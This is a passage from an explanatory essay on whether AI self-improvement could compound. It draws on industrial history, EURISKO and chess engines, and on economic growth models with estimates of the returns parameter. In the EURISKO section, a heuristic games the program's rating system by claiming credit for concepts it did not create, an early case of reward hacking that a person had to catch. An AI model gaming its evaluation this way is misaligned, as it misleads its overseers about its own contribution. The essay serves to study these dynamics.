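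Nuvolari credits the sharing of information with the faster progress. The timing supports this, but Trevithick's engine appeared at almost the same time, and the high price of coal gave people in Cornwall more reason than most to save fuel. Some of the early gain also came from running old engines better. At the Stray Park mine, the duty of an existing Boulton and Watt engine doubled within three years of the first report on it.

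Nuvolari writes in *Data for engineering design* that the rapid phase lasted until about 1846, when diminishing returns set in. By then the best engines turned roughly a tenth of the coal's heat into useful work. Later steam engine designs did much better, so the diminishing returns were specific to the Cornish design. Engineers also needed new engines to experiment on. When Cornish mining went into recession after the 1850s, the mines built fewer engines, and the average duty slowly declined.

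### When rivals stopped sharing

The economic historian Robert Allen named this kind of progress "collective invention" in a 1983 study of Cleveland, an ironmaking district in north-east England. Its blast furnaces turned ore into iron by burning coke in a blast of heated air. Between 1850 and 1875, Cleveland's firms saved fuel by raising the height of their furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more and the temperature of the blast from about 600°F to 1,400°F.

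Firms described their new furnaces at engineering meetings, in journals and to visitors. If a tall furnace ran cheaply, the next firm could build one a little taller, or avoid the risk by copying the proven design. Nuvolari explains in *Open source software development* that their reasons for sharing resembled those in Cornwall. Independent engineers built their reputations on published results, and most furnace owners also had rights to local iron ore, which became more valuable as the district's furnaces improved.

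By 1873 Cleveland was producing more than a tenth of the world's pig iron, the crude iron that comes out of a blast furnace. Within a few years, steel and foreign competition threatened its position. The local ore contained phosphorus, which the first cheap steelmaking process couldn't remove. James (2013), in *Growth and Transition in the Cleveland Iron and Steel Industry*, finds that the district eventually switched to steel. But its firms had spent 25 years learning to make iron more cheaply, and that knowledge was worth less once customers wanted steel.

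Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing New Technology Without Dissipating Rents*, offer a more general explanation of why sharing ends. While a new technology competes mainly with an older one, the old technology sets the price, so a rival's improvement does a firm little harm. Once the old technology is gone, the firms compete with one another and start to guard what they know.

American steel rail makers followed this pattern closely. From 1866 the owners of the main patents gave each licensed mill a set of plans and trained two of its staff, and in return the mill had to give the owners access. The leading engineers met often to discuss problems. In 1877 steel rails made up more than half of US rail sales for the first time, and that year the mills closed the scheme to newcomers.

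American weaving had an earlier period of free exchange. The labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth on a power loom fell from 15.9 minutes in 1819 to 8.3 in 1835, and most of the inventions responsible were unpatented or had patents that nobody enforced. The Boston Manufacturing Company, a leading firm, stopped selling licences because it could earn more than $200 a year by using a loom to make cloth, compared with a single $15 fee for licensing one. Loom patents increased sharply from 1833, when the industry's growth slowed.

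If AI develops in the same way, the leading companies will share less as they compete more. The feedback loop could still run inside each company, which would build on its own earlier designs and experiment records. But fewer people would study each design, and several companies might learn the same lesson separately.

### Tools that help make better tools

Cornish engines pumped water and had no part in designing the next engine. Tools are a closer analogy to AI because they can help make their successors.

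Watt's steam engine leaked steam unless its cylinder was accurately round, a problem the ironmaster John Wilkinson solved in 1775 with a new boring machine. One of the first commercial Watt engines, built in 1776, then supplied air to a blast furnace at one of Wilkinson's ironworks, so an engine improved by a better tool was helping to make the iron for more tools.

A machine tool that merely copies itself can't become more accurate. A screw-cutting lathe, for example, guides its blade with a screw of its own, and any error in that screw reappears in the new one. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth helped spread a solution to a similar problem, how to make a flat metal surface without a flat surface to copy. If a worker scrapes two plates until they fit together, one may be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. The worker can avoid this by scraping three plates until every pair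 fits. If the first plate were domed, both of the others would have to be hollow, and those two wouldn't fit each other. All the pairs fit only when all three plates are flat.

The extra accuracy comes from the method of comparison and a person's skill in using it. Better measurement made much further progress possible. In 1776 Boulton was delighted with a 50-inch-wide cylinder that was accurate to within the thickness of a shilling, about a millimetre. By the 1850s, Whitworth had a measuring machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch, though no workshop could cut metal that finely.

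A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile its own code. Suppose an old compiler turns a new compiler's code into a working program that takes 100 seconds to translate a large file. The new compiler produces instructions that run twice as fast as the old one's, so when it compiles itself, the result does the same job in 50 seconds. Compiling it again brings no further gain, because the same code and the same translation rules produce the same program. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this fact to detect bugs by having GCC compile itself repeatedly and checking that the last two versions match.

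Any further gain has to come from a new idea about how to translate code. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that such ideas had made programs only about 4% faster per year, enough to double their speed every 18 years. The estimate was partly a joke and leaves out the time that compilers save programmers, but it does show that this kind of self-application guarantees little improvement.

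Chips have improved far more quickly. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which joins two large chips in one package, has 208 billion. The count doubled more than 26 times in 53 years, or once every two years. Intel's engineers drew the 4004's layout by hand, which would be impractical with billions of transistors. Modern designers describe what a chip should do, and software running on earlier chips generates most of the circuits, places them and connects them.

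Better chips helped people design better chips, yet the doubling time stayed close to two years. The task grew harder as the tools improved, and Bloom and colleagues found that the industry needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart thought that a group should work directly on its ability to invent tools, which better tools for one task may not improve. He outlined a plan for this in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*.

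Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute built a computer system for writing, linking and sharing documents, and used it to write the laboratory's own programs, plans and reports. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping. The people who ran into problems with the system could change it themselves. A public demonstration in 1968 included the mouse, links between documents, and two people editing the same text from different places.

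He later divided an organisation's work into three levels. Activity A is its ordinary work, such as writing software. Activity B improves A, perhaps by producing a better editor. Activity C improves B, for example by finding a quicker way to learn which tools the programmers need. If B makes A 10% more productive each year, A is 2.6 times as productive after ten years. If C also raises the yearly gain by one percentage point each year, from 10% in the first year to 19% in the tenth, A becomes 3.9 times as productive. The second case would be recursive gain, because the group is getting better at improving.

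It's unclear whether Engelbart's laboratory achieved recursive improvement. The group was inventive but kept no record of whether each improvement took less work than the one before. Its system was also hard to learn. In the 1970s several of its best people left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, outside funding shrank, and the institute sold the system. The mouse and linked documents eventually spread across the computer industry, so most of the benefit went to people outside the group.

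The laboratory also lacked a partner that could do research. Its computer stored and displayed ideas, but people still had to have them.

### EURISKO and its author

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to give a computer that role. His first attempt, AM (Automated Mathematician), began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of an idea. The program altered and combined concepts, then kept the results that its rules rated as interesting. It arrived at numbers, addition, multiplication and division. It found the primes by looking for numbers with very few divisors.

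After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, as Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). It began inventing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that rules about sets were a poor guide to the arithmetic AM had discovered. He added some new heuristics by hand, which helped slightly.

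Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to find new heuristics for itself. It stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could alter, combine or rate others. In 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involved about 50 design decisions, so the possible fleets were too numerous to try them all.

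Lenat gave EURISKO 146 concepts from the game and left it running at night. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and learned from the results. For example, it found that cheap armour could stop energy guns, and lowered the guns' rating from 500 to 100. In the mornings, Lenat read what it had done, encouraged the promising ideas and removed mistakes. After some 10,000 battles they had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Their opponents typically brought about 20 fast ships with lighter armour and one enormous gun each. In the first battle, EURISKO's side lost 50 ships but sank 19 of the opponent's 20, and it later won the tournament.

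Lenat estimated that the credit should be split 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important. He saw the importance of the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. Other researchers had no copy of the program for decades, so they couldn't check how much it did without him.

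EURISKO's second win, the next year, is better evidence of recursive gain. The organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat said that in the first year, EURISKO could not have found a winning fleet in a week. This time it could reuse general heuristics from its earlier battles. But Lenat had also gained experience, and the new game still had much in common with the old one.

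EURISKO had some success outside the game. It made parts of its own code more efficient and found a new design for a computer memory cell, although the cell was best built on a Möbius strip, a twisted loop with only one side. But its self-improvement never led to rapid progress.

EURISKO's heuristics could exploit the way the program rated them. It recorded which heuristic had created each concept and gave higher ratings to heuristics that created good ones. Lenat noticed one whose rating kept rising, and found that all it did was look for highly rated concepts and enter its own name as their creator. This was an early case of reward hacking that a person had to catch.

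A deeper problem was that useful heuristics are hard to find by altering old ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. AM represented mathematical ideas as very short programs in LISP, a language well suited to mathematics, so a random change often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, and most changes made them useless. Lenat came to believe that a program needs a great deal of general knowledge before it can learn much on its own. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge by hand, and he worked on it for the rest of his life.

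### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Modern language models have the general knowledge that EURISKO lacked, but chess engines have improved for decades without such knowledge. The record of their improvement is unusually clear because developers can test each change over thousands of games.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws. Stockfish judged positions with formulas written by people, while AlphaZero used a large neural network and examined far fewer positions. DeepMind published the method but not the program, and in 2018 volunteers began to reproduce AlphaZero as an open-source engine called Leela Chess Zero.

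Stockfish's developers couldn't add a network of that size because it would have slowed the engine's search far too much. They found a solution in NNUE, a small network that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. NNUE takes advantage of how little changes from one position to the next. A typical move takes a piece off one square and puts it on another, so the engine can keep most of its previous calculation and update only the part that concerns those squares.

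Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020 and gained roughly 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. If one player has a rating *d* points higher than another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 90 points gives an expected score of 63%, and a lead of 50 gives 57%.

The first of these networks learned from Stockfish's own evaluations. From 2021, Stockfish's developers also used positions that Leela had played and evaluated, so the small, fast network could learn from the large, slow one. In the developers' tests, each major release from Stockfish 13 to Stockfish 17 added between about 15 and 50 points. The developers changed the networks and the search at the same time, so these totals don't isolate the effect of Leela's data.

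Stockfish's developers thus built on a design from shogi, training data from a rival and a large body of their own code. People studied all of this and proposed most of the changes, and volunteers' computers played the test games that determined which to keep. There was no sign of a runaway process, as the largest gain came when NNUE was introduced and later ones were smaller. Draws between top engines have also become so common that testers start many games from unbalanced positions to get decisive results.

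A stronger Stockfish produces better training data, but it is no better at writing code or designing a network. AlphaZero's training is the closest thing to recursion in chess. Its network guided the choice of moves, the results of the games improved the network, and the better network produced better games. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours, but by the end of the nine-hour run it was improving only very slowly. The program could improve only its play, because people had fixed its method of learning in advance.

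### What Hanson, Yudkowsky and Davidson take from history

Four of these cases have a measure that allows a rough comparison of growth rates:

| Case | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish engines, 1813–1838 | Average duty | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Power looms, 1819–1835 | Cloth per hour of labour | 4.1% | 17 years |
| Compilers, Proebsting's estimate | Speed of programs | 4% | 18 years |
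| Chips, 1971–2024 | Transistors | 41% | 2 years |

Only the chips come close to steady exponential growth over a long period. The Cornish average grew in bursts, and the figures for looms and compilers are averages, so their growth could have been uneven too. Growth in Cornwall clearly accelerated once, from less than 1% a year before 1812 to 3.7% afterwards, after a change in how people worked and the introduction of a new type of engine. The growth rate didn't keep rising as the engines improved.

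In his 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth within each era was fairly steady, and the rate jumped when a new era began. If another jump of similar size occurred, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The figures for prehistory are rough, and two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, but they show that a long period of steady growth can end abruptly.

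Hanson debated the subject later that year with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth but doubted that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. He thought most progress consists of modest improvements by many people, and that innovators gain more by trading with the rest of the economy than by working alone. He cited Engelbart, whose group had set out to improve its own tools but hadn't outgrown its rivals.

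Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was "insufficiently recursive". The mouse and linked documents made researchers somewhat more productive, but they did not change the human brain, which did the inventing. He argued that the same is true of nearly all technological history, so steady growth under those conditions is weak evidence about a system that can redesign the thing that does the research.

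Chips illustrate his point. Suppose human researchers need two years to double the speed of chips. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take two years, the second a year, the third six months, and so on. The total would stay below four years however many doublings followed. But this assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each took twice as much as the one before, the faster researchers would still need two years every time. The example also ignores the time needed to build factories and test new chips, which faster thinking wouldn't shorten as much.

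The engineering cases support Hanson's account of how improvements arise. Pole couldn't attribute the progress of Cornish engines to particular people, and Stockfish combined ideas from several groups within a few years of AlphaZero's victory. The cases give less support to his expectation that improvements will spread. Stockfish could use Leela's data because both projects were open, but the American steelmakers closed their scheme to newcomers as soon as they had something to lose.

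Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examines the theory that a feedback loop accelerated growth in the distant past. More people had more ideas, which let them produce more food and so support more people. The loop weakened from the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if people can use extra wealth to build more AI workers, and those workers produce further ideas. Like Yudkowsky, Davidson thinks it matters whether the number or quality of researchers can grow with the technology, but he bases his argument on economic models and gives weight to the chance that bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth.

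EURISKO is the only case here in which a program helped to invent the methods that guided its own research, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this case too. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reaction that dies out because each event triggers, on average, less than one more. EURISKO's improvements led to some further improvements, but too few to keep the process going, and he thought a better-designed system could sustain it. Hanson agreed with Lenat's own conclusion, arguing that clever design matters less than people think and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

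## When improvement compounds and when it fades

Economists model whether better tools speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Their model has a threshold between growth that accelerates and growth that fades, similar to the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison.

### The growth model

Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. Let *R* be research input, the total effort that goes into improving the software. Then

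growth rate of *S* = *k* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which *S* rises per year, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The economist Charles Jones proposed this kind of model in 1995 to explain growth in ordinary economies.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this reduced gain the stepping-on-toes effect.

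The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort can achieve. Some of the easy gains in AI are already gone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can do only once.

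The returns parameter combines the two exponents:

*r* = λ / β

To keep the growth rate steady, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *S*^β. Each doubling of research input then brings *r* doublings of efficiency. Doubling the input therefore makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient if *r* is 1.2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

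growth rate of *S* = *k* · *S*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which means that *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down. (Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

### Adding people

In a human-AI team, people supply part of the research input. A simple formula for this is

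*R* = *H*^(1−*a*) · *S*^*a*

where *H* is human effort and *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly research depends on AI. If *H* stays fixed, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*a*λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if *a* · *r* is above 1.

The table shows what happens with λ = 1, *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one year. These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast.

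| Doubling of *S* | AI does all the research (*a* = 1) | AI and people contribute equally (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.7 months | 15.1 months |
| 4th | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| 7th | 6 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| All ten | 6.3 years | 34.9 years |

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before under full automation, but about 1.26 times as long when *a* = 0.5. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but only the fully automated team gains researchers fast enough to offset this difficulty. Growth accelerates once *a* exceeds 0.83.

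Companies usually hire more people as they grow, which can keep progress going below the threshold. If human effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at *r*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ar*) times that rate. With *r* = 1.2 and human effort rising by 10% a year, efficiency would grow by 12% a year without AI, 15% with *a* = 0.5 and 60% with *a* = 0.8. In the last case, AI makes long-run progress five times as fast, but progress would still slow if hiring stopped.

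A company's speed is therefore a poor guide to whether its progress is compounding. A larger research budget can speed up every doubling without changing whether each one takes more or less time than the last. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a measure that equals *a* · *r* in this model. Compounding may also be hard to see at first. In the fully automated example, the second doubling comes only about six weeks sooner than at a steady pace, and a lucky discovery could produce the same difference.

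### Infinite growth and the length of a cycle

If the fully automated example continued forever, the doubling times would add up to 9.2 years, so efficiency would become infinite after that time, which is impossible. By the fiftieth doubling, researchers would have about 30 hours to find an improvement, build it into a new system and start using it.

Ord traces the problem to the assumption that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a team benefits only after completing a cycle, and Ord calls the cycle's length the generation time. If a cycle takes six months, the team completes only 20 in ten years. Each cycle's gain is finite, however large, so capability can't become infinite in that time. For capability to become infinite in a finite period, the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into it.

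This is less reassuring than it may seem, because growth can still be faster than exponential. If four successive cycles multiplied capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, capability would end up more than 30,000 times higher, even if every cycle took the same time. Ord considers this general kind of growth, which keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity, the default form of an intelligence explosion.

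The length of a cycle also limits how quickly a small advantage can grow. By Burtsev's formula, if *a* · *r* is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, a small advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double. More research effort can't reduce that time unless it also shortens the cycle.

### How AI's share rises

The value of *a* should increase as AI takes over more tasks. In a simple model, research consists of ten equally important tasks, such as writing code and choosing experiments, and total output is the geometric mean of the effort on each. If AI does five tasks, doubling *S* doubles the effort on those five and raises total output by 41%, so *a* = 0.5. Taking over a sixth task raises *a* to 0.6. With *r* = 1.2, AI would have to do nine of the ten tasks before growth accelerated.

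This formula is generous to partial automation, because enough AI effort on some tasks can make up for any shortage of human effort on the others. In real research, a thousand more experiments may be worth little if nobody has time to decide what they mean. Tadepalli therefore uses a model in which tasks are harder to substitute for one another. People then limit total output even if AI labour is unlimited:

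maximum output = human output alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily effort on one task can replace effort on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, compared with 1 in the ten-task example. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output to at most 5.9 times what people could produce alone. The limit is about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks and over 130,000 times if it can do 99%.

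Sustained acceleration requires AI to become more efficient at tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining tasks quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit the overall pace. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more work and supply no additional labour overall. Acceleration can continue without AI ever doing every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

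This corrects a weakness of the basic model, which treats many poor researchers as equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. Ord thinks the basic model could also be too cautious, because it covers only an increase in the amount of AI labour, but real AI systems could also become more intelligent.

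To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling transfers about 60% of the remaining human work to AI. Even after excluding progress that came from more computing power, the return is 3.45, well above the capability requirement's threshold of 1.

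That rate may be too optimistic. At one doubling every 131 days, it would cut the human share by more than 99% in two years, which is hard to reconcile with how much people still do to choose problems and interpret results. Tadepalli based the 60% on the task lengths in METR's tests. Real projects contain more tasks that are long and poorly defined, so AI's share of the work has probably risen more slowly.

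### Estimates of the returns parameter

Economists can't observe λ and β separately, but they can estimate *r* from history. When growth has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Bloom and colleagues' 2020 study of research productivity is the best-known evidence that improvements get harder to find. By their count, doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research input, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so *r* for chips was about 5. Research productivity can therefore fall sharply while *r* remains far above 1. Chip progress didn't accelerate, probably because people did most of the research and better chips did not create more of them.

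There is another way to read Bloom and colleagues' data. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an online essay, points out that research on a given product may get harder while inventors keep moving to new products that still have room to improve. In AI, β could likewise be high within one family of designs but lower for the field as a whole, because researchers can switch approaches when one stops yielding gains.

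Several groups have estimated *r* for software directly. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several software fields with how fast research input had grown. That year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated *r* for computer vision, as did Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also studied language models. Tadepalli compares these results with a new estimate based mainly on how fast the computing power needed to run a model at a given performance level has fallen.

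| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

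Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration after full automation. But only Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, and the low end of that range is just above 1. The estimates also share some methods and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for efficiency progress, the growth of research staff and four other quantities. Both requirements for sustained acceleration held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for noisy historical data. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated,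 will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%.

### How strong the loop is now

Most of those studies examine what would happen after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill and six other economists, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough for improvement to compound. Its first, rough estimate of *r* is about 1, because software efficiency had been tripling each year, and so had research staff and computing power.

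Next, they needed to know how much a better model speeds up research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. At a fixed level of training compute, raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more software efficiency. When *r* is 1, research productivity has to rise by the same proportion as efficiency for progress to keep its pace, so each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive.

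Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers little or no benefit when 3.7 Sonnet was released. By the time of Opus 4.8, surveyed Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

This is about 0.6 times the required 15%, so *a* · *r* is about 0.6. With λ = 1, if human effort and computing power stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

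The true figure for that period could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and research also depends on experiments that don't speed up when engineers work faster. But the effect of each point could also have increased recently, which an average wouldn't show. Suppose the first 12 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last four produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those last four points would then have raised productivity by about 28%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect of each additional point is probably growing.

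Their calculation is therefore reasonable evidence against self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period, but weak evidence about the newest models. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Feedback from chips, money and other companies

The threshold for software alone may be too strict, because better AI can also help produce better chips and earn the money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that several feedback loops can produce explosive growth together even if none could alone. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research combined with only 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The infinity is again an artefact of the mathematics,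 but the result shows how much a little automation elsewhere could add. These wider loops take longer because people have to build factories and power plants.

Companies can reinforce one another in a similar way. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement at that company and 0.4 at the other. Each company's progress would fade if it worked alone, since 0.7 is below 1. When the companies learn from each other, each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total, so progress compounds. Burtsev derives the general rule for any number of companies. By this reasoning, competition could weaken the loop in AI if it led to secrecy, as it did in steelmaking. If the two companies stopped learning from each other, each improvement would lead to only 0.7 more.

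### Problems with the estimates

The data behind *r* cover only a few years, and small choices can move the result across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent software progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research input tripled each year, the first figure would give an *r* of 0.37 and the second would give 2.1.

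The result also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If staff and chips had equal weight, Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, which would imply a slowdown rather than slight acceleration.

The historical method also assumes steady growth, which recursive improvement would disrupt. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions whether λ would stay the same after automation. The number of human researchers has grown two- or threefold a year, but a company with automated researchers might expand its workforce a thousandfold in a short time. Some experiments must wait for the results of others, and a million researchers are useful only if they have different things to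 do. A λ estimated from human teams could therefore be much too high for a vast AI workforce.

Trammell still considers acceleration possible, because better methods of coordination may raise the number of researchers who can work usefully at once. If those methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, acceleration takes longer. If they only keep pace with the technology, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, so moving from human to AI teams could greatly improve coordination, though nobody knows how long such improvements could continue.

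Another objection is that past software gains may have depended on growing computing power. Some algorithms save little compute in a small model but a lot in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. If so, an estimate of *r* from a period when compute was growing quickly would be too high for a period when it wasn't.

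But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were trying to build large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with the chips they already had. The historical data can't show how many such methods exist. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the model to company data and got conflicting results, so it is also unsettled whether computing power should enter the model as a separate input.

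### How far efficiency can rise

Even if *r* is above 1 today, it may not stay there. Some parts of AI development have an obvious limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Developers can filter out the worst training data only once. However, AI may be able to keep designing new training tasks.

By Amdahl's law, the parts that haven't improved also limit the overall gain. Suppose a training process has two equally expensive steps, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls by 45%. Cutting that step's cost by another 90% saves only another 4.5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, especially on problems where a computer can easily check the answer. They also think AI could plausibly become much better at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at work that is harder to measure.

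Burtsev gives a more general version of this argument. As a research approach nears its limit, further improvements become so difficult that compounding stops, even if AI is still speeding up the research. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Such a limit may still be far off. If software efficiency could rise another thousandfold before improvements became much harder, it could double about ten more times. In the fully automated example, those ten doublings would take 6.3 years, and the last five would take just over two.

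## Limits set by computing power, experiment time and checking

The fully automated example assumes that research needs only researchers. Real AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, time for the experiments to finish, and a way to check that the results are genuine. If any of these grows more slowly than the research workforce, adding researchers helps less and less. Tadepalli notes that the simulations described earlier cover only how far AI can replace human thinking. The 49% that showed sustained acceleration therefore leave out any shortage of computing power.

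### Amdahl's law

The simplest limit is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that spread their work over several processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 for writing code and analysing results and 10 for waiting while chips run the experiments. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speedup of 5.3. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does them instantly, the project takes 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed ten.

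Tadepalli's limit for the same 90% was about 370, because in that model extra effort on the automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on the others. Amdahl's law assumes it can't. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether teams can make such substitutions in practice, for example by analyzing the last experiment carefully instead of running another.

The economist Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He finds that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The first two correspond to *p* and *s*. The third is the hardest to measure in AI research, and most of the disagreement about computing power is over its size.

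### Labour and experiments

Researchers who have no chips can't tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and chips are no use to a laboratory with nothing to test. To represent this, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

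pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

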